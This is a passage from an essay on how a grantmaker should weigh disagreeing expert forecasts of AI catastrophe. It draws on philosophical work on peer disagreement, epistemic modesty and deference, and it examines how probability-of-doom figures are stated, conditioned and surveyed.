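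The Bayesian models of source reliability can produce the same symmetry if the listener's starting credence already allows for her own mistakes. Suppose that the grantmaker and a forecaster each answer 80% of questions like this one correctly, that their errors are independent, and that both answers were equally likely before they began. She concludes that AGI will not arrive by 2030, so her credence that it will should be 20%. The forecaster then says that it will. Bayes' rule raises her credence to 50%, so the chance that she is right and the chance that the forecaster is right both fall from 80% to 50%.

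If she had started at 5% instead, she would end at about 17% and be 83% sure that the forecaster was wrong. That confidence would be justified only if she got 95% of such questions right. The charge of circularity is therefore strongest against listeners who are surer of their own answers than their record warrants, although using a starting credence is not circular in itself.

Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, thinks that Elga's argument proves too much. In a case that Christensen adapts from him, a graduate student in meteorology meets a stranger who disagrees with her about one claim, then another, then a couple of dozen more that are largely unrelated. It seems reasonable for her to conclude that the stranger is bad at meteorology, although their disagreements are her only evidence.

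Christensen replies that she can reach this conclusion without relying on her own answers, and he illustrates this with almanacs. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. An owner who is sure that hers is a good one compares it with a stranger's. If the two contradict each other on one yes-or-no fact, her confidence in her own almanac's answer falls from 98% to 60%. After a contradiction on a second, unrelated fact, her confidence in the first answer rises to 93%, and a third takes it above 99%. Two good almanacs hardly ever contradict each other several times in a row, so the stranger's is almost certainly a bad one. She can see this without an opinion on any of the facts, provided she has independent grounds for thinking that her own almanac is not the bad one.

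Both conditions are hard to meet in the dispute about AI. Someone who expects AI to improve suddenly may for that reason also expect it to arrive soon and to escape control, so a listener who rejects all three claims may have only one independent disagreement with that person. A newcomer also has less reason than the owner of a good almanac to be sure that the other person is the one with bad judgment.

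### The restaurant bill

Christensen's best-known example is a dinner for five. The friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, each has been right half the time. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks that each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. Their high confidence beforehand makes no difference, even if each usually gets 99% of these sums right, because the other's record is just as good.

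Now suppose the friend announces a share of $450, which is more than the whole table's bill. The person who got $43 should barely change their mind. Christensen's explanation is that they can compare $450 with the total, a check that goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has probably not made it. Anyone who made this check would reject $450, even if it were their own answer. The person therefore favours $43 because the check is more reliable than the arithmetic, no matter who does either. This is consistent with the independence principle, which they would seem to breach if they dismissed $450 simply because it can't be right.

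Elga discusses a similar case, in which one person gets $28 and a friend gets $280. He considers how likely the person would have thought they were to be right, before doing the sum, if the friend's answer struck them as insane. Most people would expect to be right in such a dispute. But if the friend finds $28 just as insane, and each of them has had to back down in about half of their past disputes of this kind, they should still regard themselves as equally likely to be right.

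An estimate of 99% may strike the grantmaker as absurd, but she can't check it as reliably as she could check one share against the whole bill. The number itself isn't impossible, and the expert may also find 5% absurd. To discount the expert on Elga's terms, she would need some reason to think that her sense of absurdity is more reliable than the expert's in disputes of this kind.

Some beliefs count against the person who holds them, even under the independence principle. Christensen mentions someone confident of being the messiah and a parent confident that their child is the best violinist in the school. A listener can doubt both from general knowledge about delusions and parents, without first settling whether this person is the messiah or how well this child plays. Elga says he would stop trusting a weather forecaster who was confident it would rain eggplants.

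The grantmaker could justifiably trust an expert less for saying 99% if she had evidence that people who are nearly certain about unprecedented events are usually overconfident. She could accept that evidence whatever she thought about AI, because it is about a kind of forecaster. Shah's claim that an expert's credences affect how much weight the expert deserves therefore need not be circular, as long as the listener has grounds other than her own estimate of the risk.

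### When people disagree about everything connected with the question

You can easily set aside the reasoning behind a sum, because little else depends on it. Elga gives a harder case, in which Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she concludes that Beth would be less likely than she is to get the question right. She can therefore discount Beth's opinion on abortion without relying on her own.

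One objection is that Ann's reasoning is still circular. She assumes that she is right about souls and rights, which Beth also disputes, so she ought to treat the disputed questions as one and set aside her views on all of them. Elga answers that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth, because her views about who is good at ethics depend on her views about ethics. Asking her to judge Beth without her ethical views is a little like asking what someone would think of Jennifer Lopez if they set aside the fact that humans have bodies. Elga's rule gives no answer in such a case.

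Christensen is not sure that Ann has so little left to judge Beth by, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He also thinks that the pressure to compromise fades gradually as a disagreement widens, while on Elga's account it would vanish once Ann no longer has a definite opinion of Beth.

Christensen's own solution begins with a stranger in an aluminium foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded. The stranger disputes almost everything that people could use to show independently that he is a worse judge than they are. If people had to move towards anyone whom they could not show to be a worse judge, they would have to take him seriously and would end up doubting nearly all their beliefs. Christensen therefore suggests that people should move only as far as they have independent reason to think that the other person is a good judge. A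 wider disagreement usually leaves fewer such reasons, so people have less reason to move.

Disagreements about AI risk fall between the restaurant bill case and the abortion case. An expert who puts the risk at 99% and one who puts it at 5% will probably also disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve itself and whether anyone can control it. On Elga's account, each may already consider the other a poor judge of such things. He accepts that people who follow his rule will mostly defer to advisers who share their views on related matters. He adds that they should still listen to opposing arguments, and that they would still defer more than most people do now. But if everyone in a field deferred mostly to like-minded advisers, the views of its two camps could move further apart, as those of the polarised agents did in the simulations by Hahn and colleagues.

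A newcomer like the grantmaker has few settled views about AI to appeal to, so she has less of an excuse than Ann. She also agrees with both experts on a great deal, including most of science and history, and can judge them on that.

### Letting the evidence or a strong justification count

Kelly's main objection to splitting the difference is that it ignores the evidence people started with. He imagines two peers who study the same evidence, which in fact supports a credence of 0.2. Christensen calls them Right, who arrives at 0.2, and Wrong, who arrives at 0.8. If both move to 0.5, they move equally far, although only Wrong made a mistake. Two peers who both misread the evidence and arrived at 0.7 and 0.9 would settle on 0.8, and Kelly doubts that splitting the difference could make that credence rational. On his total evidence view, what people should believe after a disagreement depends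 on both the original evidence and who believes what, so Right should end up below 0.5.

Christensen replies that the equal weight view covers only how to respond to the disagreement, which is one piece of evidence, and isn't meant to correct earlier mistakes. Wrong still has a good reason to reread the evidence. Christensen does accept Kelly's verdict for a third person who reads the evidence correctly and then learns what Right and Wrong think. For that person, Right's answer partly offsets Wrong's. But Right can't treat her own answer as confirmation of itself, so she has only Wrong's answer to check hers against.

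When the grantmaker compares two experts, she is a third person of this sort, except that she can't be sure she is reading the evidence correctly, and she may have got her 5% from one of them.

Jennifer Lackey (2008) argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* that how much a disagreement should change a person's mind depends on how much justified confidence they had beforehand and what they know about their own situation. Suppose the diner who got $43 had done the sum several times on paper and with a calculator, and the friend, who appeared to have done the same, still said $45. Most people would stick with $43. The diner knows that she was sober, attentive and sincere, but she can't be as sure that her friend wasn't joking.

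Lackey thinks that such cases refute the independence principle. Christensen disagrees, because the diner could have made the whole argument before seeing the bill. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, worries instead that, on the most straightforward reading of Lackey's view, this kind of self-knowledge always breaks the tie in favour of a person with high justified confidence, which would permit dogmatism.

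The next table shows how these views apply to the grantmaker's estimate of 5% and an expert's 99%. The starting assumption is that she has no independent reason to think either of them is the better judge.

| View | May her 5% count against the expert? | Where she might end up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (Elga) | No more than the expert's 99% counts against her | About 52%, if she averages |
| Equal weight, with many related disagreements | Not directly, but her views on related questions may | Closer to 5%, or no definite answer |
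| Independence (Christensen) | No, though she need not move far if she knows little about the expert | Between 5% and 52% |
| Total evidence (Kelly) | Yes, if the evidence really does support 5% | Between 5% and 52% if it does, and possibly above 52% if it supports a much higher figure |
| Justified confidence (Lackey) | Only if her 5% has very strong support | Near 5% if it has, much higher if not |

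The 52% is only a rough guide, because giving two people equal weight does not always mean averaging their figures. Christensen describes two peers who separately reach 92% and 91%, each having lowered their confidence a little to allow for error. When they learn each other's figures, each has less reason to fear a mistake, so both may reasonably raise their confidence above 92%.

Kelly's and Lackey's views give the grantmaker less freedom in practice than in theory to count her own opinion against the expert's. She can't tell from her own perspective whether she is Right or Wrong, and a month's reading about an unprecedented event supports her opinion far less than checking a sum with a calculator supports the answer. Given how little she knows, she probably should not have counted herself as the expert's equal either. Elga's rule would then move her well past 52%, if this were the only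 expert she had heard.

Some philosophers think a novice should go further and replace her own reasons with an authority's judgment. Lange (2025) sets out the usual argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, a paper on when people should defer to AI systems. The argument is that if an authority reliably does better than you, mixing in your own reasons can only make your answers worse. Lange prefers that people add the authority's judgment to their own reasons, and thinks they should not defer when a comparably reliable authority disagrees. The grantmaker has one expert at 99% and another at 5%, so under that rule she can't simply defer to either.

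Philosophers have not settled this dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's principle and defends a revised version. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) reports a largely negative reception for the view that people should become much less confident when they meet disagreement. Christensen told the online magazine 3:16 AM that the opposition of other good philosophers has made him significantly less confident in the view, though he suspects he is still a bit more confident than it permits.

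### Epistemic modesty

A person who disagrees with many judges has more reason to give way. Elga considers someone who gets one answer to a sum while 99 people who are equally good at arithmetic get another. That person's own answer should then count for almost nothing. Even weak judges become reliable in large numbers if their errors are independent. If each of 99 such judges has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But experts on AI have read the same books and talked to one another, so a hundred of them provide much less than a hundred independent checks.

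In 2017, Gregory Lewis defended a strong form of this idea, called epistemic modesty. Lewis argued that on most questions people should pay "scarcely any attention" to the view they find most persuasive and should instead follow an idealised consensus of experts. The grantmaker would then adopt neither her own 5% nor one expert's 99%, however persuasive she found that expert.

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in *Against Modest Epistemology* in the same year. The economist Philip Trammell summarises the argument in *Ingroup Deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky thought something must be wrong with modesty because it would require people to take seriously the possibility that God exists, or that they themselves are as deluded as a patient in a psychiatric ward. He recommended instead that people track how reliable they and others are, and give more credit to those with better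 records.

Trammell gives both possibilities some credence and doesn't find that absurd. He thinks keeping track of reliability is reasonable in practice, but asks what to do when the people on the other side have also kept track and come to trust someone else. Ngo, who argued with Trammell in the comments, called modesty an extremely strong sceptical argument and noted that even its supporters don't follow it consistently. He had not seen any of them give a principled way to decide when to act on one's own judgment.

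A modest person still has to choose a panel of experts. In his research, Trammell had often assumed that he and his readers were no better informed overall than other people, and had adopted those people's beliefs. He came to think this only hid the problem, because adopting the majority view still means choosing a side.

### Where an unusual belief came from

Trammell proposes a rule for responding to someone's unusual belief without judging who is right. The rule depends on whether the person came to the belief through learning or held it from the start. You move towards the belief if it owes more to learning than an outsider would guess, and away from it if it owes less.

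The rule rests on a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, and both facts are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Aumann proved that the two can't then assign different probabilities to an event while it is common knowledge whose is higher. Anyone who learned that the other's probability was higher would take this as a sign that the other had evidence they lacked, and would raise their own. So different information can't fully explain a lasting public disagreement. The two people must also have started from different assumptions or reasoned differently, or at least suspect each other of having done so.

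Trammell uses this against a common defence of Yudkowsky. When people point out that Mark Zuckerberg thinks AI is much less dangerous than Yudkowsky does, some reply that Zuckerberg has not studied the arguments. But Zuckerberg could have raised his estimate just by hearing Yudkowsky's, without reading anything. That he hasn't is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view, and Trammell thinks this evidence is stronger the more of an expert Yudkowsky is. Sikh scholars probably know the arguments about Sikhism best, but most people don't conclude from this that Sikhism is true.

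Differences in information still matter, as Trammell shows with an example. Half of a population are sceptics, who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start with 1/2. Everyone knows this. A researcher, A, then investigates the claim. Everyone agrees beforehand that her findings have a 1/10 chance of justifying a rise of 1/6 in a credence, a 1/10 chance of justifying a fall of 1/6, and an 8/10 chance of being uninformative. Afterwards A announces a credence of 1/2.

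She could have got there in two ways:

- A began as a sceptic at 1/3 and found evidence worth another 1/6. The probability of this is 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20.
- A began as an enthusiast at 1/2 and found nothing. The probability of this is 1/2 × 8/10 = 8/20.

Finding nothing is eight times as likely as finding something, so a listener who knows only A's announcement thinks there is a 1/9 chance that she found something. The listener should therefore raise their credence by 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54. That takes a sceptic from 18/54 to 19/54 and an enthusiast from 27/54 to 28/54. Listeners who know A's history should respond differently.

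| What the listener knows | Sceptic's credence | Enthusiast's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about A | 1/3 (0.33) | 1/2 (0.50) |
| Only that A now says 1/2 | 19/54 (0.35) | 28/54 (0.52) |
| A began as a sceptic and found evidence | 1/2 (0.50) | 2/3 (0.67) |
| A began as an enthusiast and found nothing | 1/3 (0.33) | 1/2 (0.50) |

A listener who knows that A used to be a sceptic can adopt a credence of 1/2 without deciding which starting point is correct, because even a sceptic should now be at 1/2. The rest of the population may find this too high, but only because they don't know how A reached her view.

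Trammell applied the rule to the effective altruism community. He gave its members' opinions slightly more weight than other people's on the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. Many had worried about this risk before there was much research on it, and people who found the idea crazy had tended to leave, but he thought learning had shaped the members' views somewhat more than sceptical outsiders would expect. He gave their opinions significantly more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because many had started with ordinary views and changed them after a lot of research. He gave their opinions less weight than other people's on polyamory, which he thought was common among them because of their personalities and not because they had studied relationships.

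The grantmaker could use the rule without relying on her own 5%. She would ask what the expert at 99% believed before studying AI, and what changed. An expert who began at 5% and moved up over years of research deserves more attention than one who expected disaster from the beginning. But the example assumes that A responds correctly to what she finds, and a real expert may have changed their mind because of a bad argument. It may also be unclear what counts as learning, since an admirer may describe a chain of thought experiments about AI as research while a critic sees a long restatement of the expert's original assumptions.

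Ngo objected that people's starting assumptions can also be a reason to trust them. He argued that effective altruists were temperamentally more open than most people to possibilities from science fiction, and that more of those possibilities had begun to come true over the previous decade or so. He saw this as a reason to defer to them more, even on views they had held from the start. Trammell answered that other people can see the same record, so anyone who gives it more weight than they do needs some further reason, such as inside information about how good it is. Trammell's reply succeeds against someone who wants to meet the strictest standard of modesty. Ngo's point seems stronger for a grantmaker who mainly wants accurate forecasts, because people whose assumptions have led to good predictions probably have better assumptions. Ngo also doubted that people should base their actions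 on credences adjusted for deference at all.

Another commenter thought Trammell gave the community too little weight. People who reason as the community does can treat its conclusions as an estimate of what they would have concluded with more time. That estimate is useful to someone who already has good grounds for trusting that way of reasoning, but relying on it becomes circular again when the method itself is in dispute.

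Another doubt was whether anyone could apply the rule fairly. People who spend a lot of time with a community usually come to think it is better informed than they had expected. Someone who knows effective altruists well and AI sceptics only slightly would therefore keep moving towards the effective altruists' views. Trammell agreed that this was a problem, but thought it was a difficulty in applying the rule rather than a fault in the rule itself.

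As a check, he suggests that people who think they know something others have missed should be able to explain why the others haven't found it worth the effort of learning. Investors, for example, could make a lot of money by correctly predicting an AI-driven boom, so they have good reason to find out why some people expect one. If they have looked into it and still disagree, the believers can't attribute the whole disagreement to their own research.

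## What an expert's number reports

The grantmaker can learn something about an expert from their credence only if she knows what it is a probability of. An expert who says 99% may mean the chance of extinction whatever anyone does, or the chance if nobody slows AI development. The figure may be the expert's own conclusion or a compromise with colleagues' views. If she misreads it, she can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still give the expert the wrong weight.

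Misreading experts' numbers became a much bigger problem in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in a widely read post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed, as millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Few of those people could have known what each researcher meant by the number.

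### An expert's own view and the view after hearing others

An expert's inside-view credence is what they conclude from their own reasoning, before adjusting for other people's opinions. Their all-things-considered credence includes that adjustment.

Geoffrey Hinton gave two estimates of existential risk from AI in a single answer, during a question-and-answer session that the AI evaluation group METR published on 27 June 2024. He thought the risk was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." A figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be about 10 to 20%, which is the figure people usually quote for him. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the "more than 50 percent" and presents it as his personal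 estimate. Both quotations are accurate, but a reader who thinks the risk is about 15% would find Hinton sensible after seeing the lower figure and alarmist after seeing the higher one.

Ngo raised this problem in the thread under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He pointed out that some people mostly state their own view while others mostly state an adjusted one, so judging both groups by their past forecasts favours the second. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Yudkowsky reasons less reliably than other people or just states his unadjusted view.

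Suppose two forecasters each privately assign 90% to the same ten claims, six of which turn out true. One states 90% every time. The other notices that colleagues are doubtful and states 60%. The first gets an average Brier score of 0.33 and the second a better score of 0.24, although their own reasoning was equally good. Ngo feared that if listeners reward better scores like the second forecaster's, people will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and those who think originally in public will lose influence.

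The scores are fair for a funder who wants one number to act on, because 60% was the better forecast and knowing when to listen to colleagues is a useful skill. They are less fair when the funder wants to combine several people's reasoning. Adjusted figures can then also distort the result, because they lead the funder to count some people's reasoning more than once.

Suppose one of four experts has an inside view of 90% and reports it. The other three each have an inside view of 10%, but they respect the first expert, so they report 50%, the average of their own view and hers.

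| Expert | Inside view | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 10% | 50% |
| Third | 10% | 50% |
| Fourth | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 30% | 60% |

The grantmaker who averages the four reports gives the first expert's reasoning a weight of 62.5%, though she thinks she is giving each expert 25%. The first expert's own report contributes 25%, and the other three reports contribute 37.5%, which is half their combined weight. The other three experts also look undecided, although each had concluded that the danger was small.

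If the grantmaker knew how the experts had blended their views, she could recover the original 10% by doubling 50% and subtracting 90%, but experts rarely say how much weight they gave to whom. The distortion also depends on who adjusts. If all four experts reported the average of all four inside views, each would report 30%, and the average of their reports would also be 30%. She might still mistake four matching reports for four independent confirmations.

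Adjusting for other people's views doesn't always change the figure. Ngo's inside-view credence in Yudkowsky's overall worldview was 15 or 20%, and he thought his all-things-considered credence was about the same. Deferring to Yudkowsky would have raised it, but deferring to the people who think he is completely wrong would have lowered it again.

The grantmaker should therefore ask for inside views if she plans to combine several experts, and for an all-things-considered view if she can consult only one. She should check that two experts have given her the same kind of figure before she decides that one is more extreme than the other.

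### Experts who doubt their own judgment

A researcher tells the grantmaker that there is a 70% chance AGI will arrive within three years, and a 20% chance that some colleague is a better judge of this than she is. Philosophers call someone like her a modest expert. Her admission seems honest and sensible, but the simplest rule for deferring to experts cannot accommodate it.

That rule is to adopt the expert's credence as your own. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of a weather app that puts the chance of a hurricane in London at 30%. You had never considered the possibility, and you now believe it to degree 0.3. In symbols, where *C* is your credence and *A* is any claim:

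*C*(*A*, given that the expert's credence in *A* is *n*) = *n*

The rule can fail when the claim is about who the expert is. Suppose the grantmaker knows that either Bob or Carol is the best judge of AI timelines, and she wants to adopt the credences of whichever it is. Bob is 80% sure that he is the best judge and gives Carol the other 20%. Conditional on Bob being the best judge, the grantmaker's credence that he is must be 100%, because every claim is certain given itself. But under the rule, her credence on that same condition must match Bob's 80%. The rule therefore works only for experts who have no doubts about their own expertise, which is an odd requirement.

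She can't escape by adopting Bob's credences one claim at a time, without taking on the whole set, except in one contrived kind of case, as Gallow proves in *Local and Global Deference*. The simplest version has three possibilities arranged in a circle. Whichever is true, the expert gives half their credence to it and half to the next one round. A listener who gives each possibility a credence of one third can then consistently adopt each of the expert's credences taken singly. But the exception disappears if the description also includes the result of an irrelevant coin toss, so Gallow concludes that philosophers can ignore the difference between adopting credences one at a time and adopting them all together.

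Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and their co-authors proposed a weaker rule called Total Trust. It applies to any quantity *X*, such as a year or a sum of money, and any threshold *t*:

If you learn that the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, your own estimate of *X* should be at least *t*.

A claim can be treated as a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a probability is an estimate of that quantity. The listener has to move far enough in the expert's direction but doesn't have to stop at the expert's number.

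Their example has two possible worlds, *a* and *b*, and a listener who gives each a credence of 0.5. She knows how the expert's credences depend on which world is real:

| World | Expert's credence in *a* | Expert's credence in *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The expert is modest because in either world they leave some chance that the credences in the other row are the ones to trust. Suppose the listener learns that the expert's credence in *a* is 0.9. The expert would say this only in world *a*, so the listener's own credence in *a* should rise to 1. If she simply adopted the expert's number, she would wrongly stop at 0.9. Total Trust permits 1, because 1 is at least 0.9. If she learns only that the expert's credence in *a* is at least 0.2, she has learned nothing, and her credence of 0.5 still satisfies Total Trust.

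She would benefit from letting this expert make decisions for her. Suppose a ticket costs 0.6 and pays 1 if *a* is true. At her credence of 0.5, she would refuse it. The expert would buy it in world *a*, for a gain of 0.4, and refuse it in world *b*, so the expert's choices are worth 0.2 to her on average. The expert's forecasts are also more accurate than hers, with an expected Brier score of 0.025 compared with her 0.25.

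Dorst and his co-authors show that, if there are finitely many possibilities and the expert shares your goals, you should prefer the expert's credences to your own for every decision exactly when you expect them to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A reasonable measure of accuracy is one that gives forecasters no incentive to misreport. Total Trust holds in the same cases.

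Modesty is therefore no reason to give an expert less weight. The researcher's 70% already includes her doubts about herself. It should be roughly a weighted average of what she would think if she learned that she was the best judge and what the other possible experts think. She admitted a 20% chance of being outclassed. If the others average 30%, she would say 80% on learning that she was the best judge, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. A listener who lowers the 70% because of the 20% chance she admitted counts the same doubt twice.

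None of this tells the grantmaker which expert to trust. Roussos concedes that rules of this kind cannot resolve disagreements between experts.

### Probabilities with a condition attached

Shah argued that a funder's choice depends heavily on whom it trusts, taking Yudkowsky's credence in doom to be about 99.99%. When Ngo questioned some of his numbers, Shah said he had heard this one second-hand. He wrote that the people who passed it on might have misspoken, misremembered or lied, or that Yudkowsky might have been giving probabilities "excluding miracles". Shah also changed his mind somewhat when he learned that Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted the figure.

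Yudkowsky uses "miracle" for a development that breaks his picture of the situation in humanity's favour. A probability that excludes miracles is conditional, because it assumes that no such development happens. Someone could put doom at 99.99% on that assumption and much lower overall. If there is a 10% chance of a miracle and humanity then has an even chance of survival, the overall chance of survival is:

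0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

These inputs are invented, but they show how much the condition matters. In Shah's calculation, pandemic prevention would be discounted by a factor of 20 instead of 10,000. The grantmaker's opinion of the expert should change too, because 95% confidence is much less extraordinary than 99.99%.

Yudkowsky's overall figure in 2022 is still unclear. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel took him to mean that there was a "virtually 100% chance" that AI would kill everyone, mainly because of an essay about dying with dignity. Yudkowsky later denied that the essay gave an absolute number and said it was about "fighting for changes in log-odds", in an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. In log-odds, doubling a 0.01% chance of survival counts for about as much as doubling a 1%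 chance, so people can discuss improvements without agreeing on the starting point. But the person he was answering pointed out that the essay had described success as remote, so Garfinkel's reading was natural.

Hinton also attributed a figure of 99.999% to Yudkowsky, in the same session in which he gave his own two figures. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects that figure, calling such certainty "an insane degree of confidence". This doesn't rule out 99.99%, but the only evidence for that figure in the 2022 exchange is what Shah had heard from others.

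Yudkowsky thinks people should stop trading single probabilities of doom altogether. One of his reasons is that they hide what the speaker thinks would happen under different policies. The companion site makes the same complaint, because people who think nobody can prevent a catastrophe may give the same number as people who think the world could prevent one but won't. Suppose two experts have these views:

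| Expert | Risk if governments halt AI development | Risk if they do not | Chance of a halt | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 1 in 8 | 80% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 1 in 8 | 80% |

On B's view, a grant that makes a halt more likely could save a great many lives, but on A's view it would achieve nothing. A funder who hears only the two overall figures would miss this difference and think that A and B agree.

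The grantmaker may also trust B about AI but not about politics. The usual formal rule for deference covers only unconditional probabilities, so she can't use it to separate the two. Roussos offers an alternative that treats whatever the expert reports, including conditional probabilities, as a constraint on the listener's new credences. She could then adopt B's conditional estimates of 10% and 90% while keeping her own view of the chance of a halt. If she puts that chance at 50%, her overall estimate is 50%, even though she has accepted everything B said about the technology.

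The LessWrong post recommends separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. A commenter objected that developers will have different techniques by the time they can build it, so the first, conditional number could greatly overstate the danger. People would also quote that number as a forecast of what will happen.

### The event and the wording

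An expert can give very different figures for different kinds of catastrophe. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. Either could appear in a list as his probability of doom. The companion site also quotes Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who gave about 20% when an interviewer asked how likely she personally was to die from AI before 2100.

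Experts can also give very different answers when what looks like the same event is described differently. In the research group AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

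The survey's answers for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation were 69 years apart, and the gap had been more than a century in the previous year's survey. Yet an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. One possible explanation is that the questionnaire asked the occupations group about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, before asking about all jobs together. This may have made them think harder about the obstacles.

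In the 2016 survey, people gave later forecasts when the question named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. An expert who says "50% by 2040" might therefore have given a probability below 50% if the question had named 2040 and asked how likely it was.

The same thing happened with questions about catastrophe. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Each respondent may have been consistent, but the second question's wording apparently brought a particular danger to mind.

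How a survey's answers are summarized also matters. For a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%, because a minority gave very high figures. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that 48% of the 738 people in the 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The same result could be reported less alarmingly by saying that just over half of them gave less than 10%.

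The dates from 2023 are no longer current forecasts. We can't learn much about whether experts have changed their minds by comparing the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 median of 2050 with the earlier 2047, because the two surveys asked about different events.

A gap between 5% and 10% is poor evidence that one expert is a better judge than another unless both have answered the same question. The gap between 5% and 99% is probably too wide to be explained by wording alone, but it could still shrink a great deal if the expert who said 99% was assuming that development continues unchecked.

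### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think careful questions would not solve the problem, because experts have no sound basis for any number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that giving such numbers launders speculation through "pseudo-quantification". They point out that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion.

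They argue that trustworthy probabilities come from records of similar cases or from established theory. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Forecasters of extinction through AI have neither, so they can rely only on their own judgment. A good forecasting record doesn't help much, because people earn such records on ordinary questions and may be much worse at judging very rare events.

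A simple calculation supports this last point. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 2% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. That result has a probability of about 13% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. Although their estimates differ by a factor of 20, the evidence from all 100 questions favours the second by only about 7 to 1, and forecasts of extinction can't be tested repeatedly like this.

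Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that assigning probabilities to such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. She worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus but was giving her own opinion. Another reader objected to the original essay's claim that policies restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. This is a good objection to that claim, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that officials shouldn't rely on the percentages.

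Several people who take the danger seriously share some of these doubts. Yudkowsky has said that most people lack the calibration training to express such a number meaningfully, and that its social role is like that of an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to give an interviewer his figure because he was not very confident in it and thought asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are. Jan Leike, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, accepted a range of 10 to 90%.

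Commenters on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* defended giving a p(doom). One said that numbers are clear and let people check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Another thought it was perfectly reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover, and crazy to discuss the risk without ever giving an overall estimate. The post itself recommends ranges, because people mean different things by "probably" and "very unlikely". A range also lets an expert show how firmly they hold the figure. Leike's range gives a funder little guidance on the size of the risk, but it shows that he is not close to certain either way.

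If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the grantmaker learns very little about AI from hearing an expert say 5% or 99%. She might still learn something about the expert, because someone who claims to be nearly certain when nobody has grounds to be gives her a reason to trust them less. Their argument therefore weakens the case for averaging experts' numbers more than it weakens Shah's claim that credences are relevant to whom she should trust.

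In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the two again rejected probability estimates as a basis for policy. They recommended resilience instead, meaning measures that limit the damage from AI whatever form it takes. The grantmaker could follow some of that advice by favouring projects that would help under most forecasts, but she would still have to divide her budget between AI safety and pandemic prevention.

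## Very confident and inconsistent credences

The grantmaker can learn something from an expert's credences before any outcome is known. She can see how close they are to 0 or 100% and, if the expert has given several, check whether they are consistent with one another.

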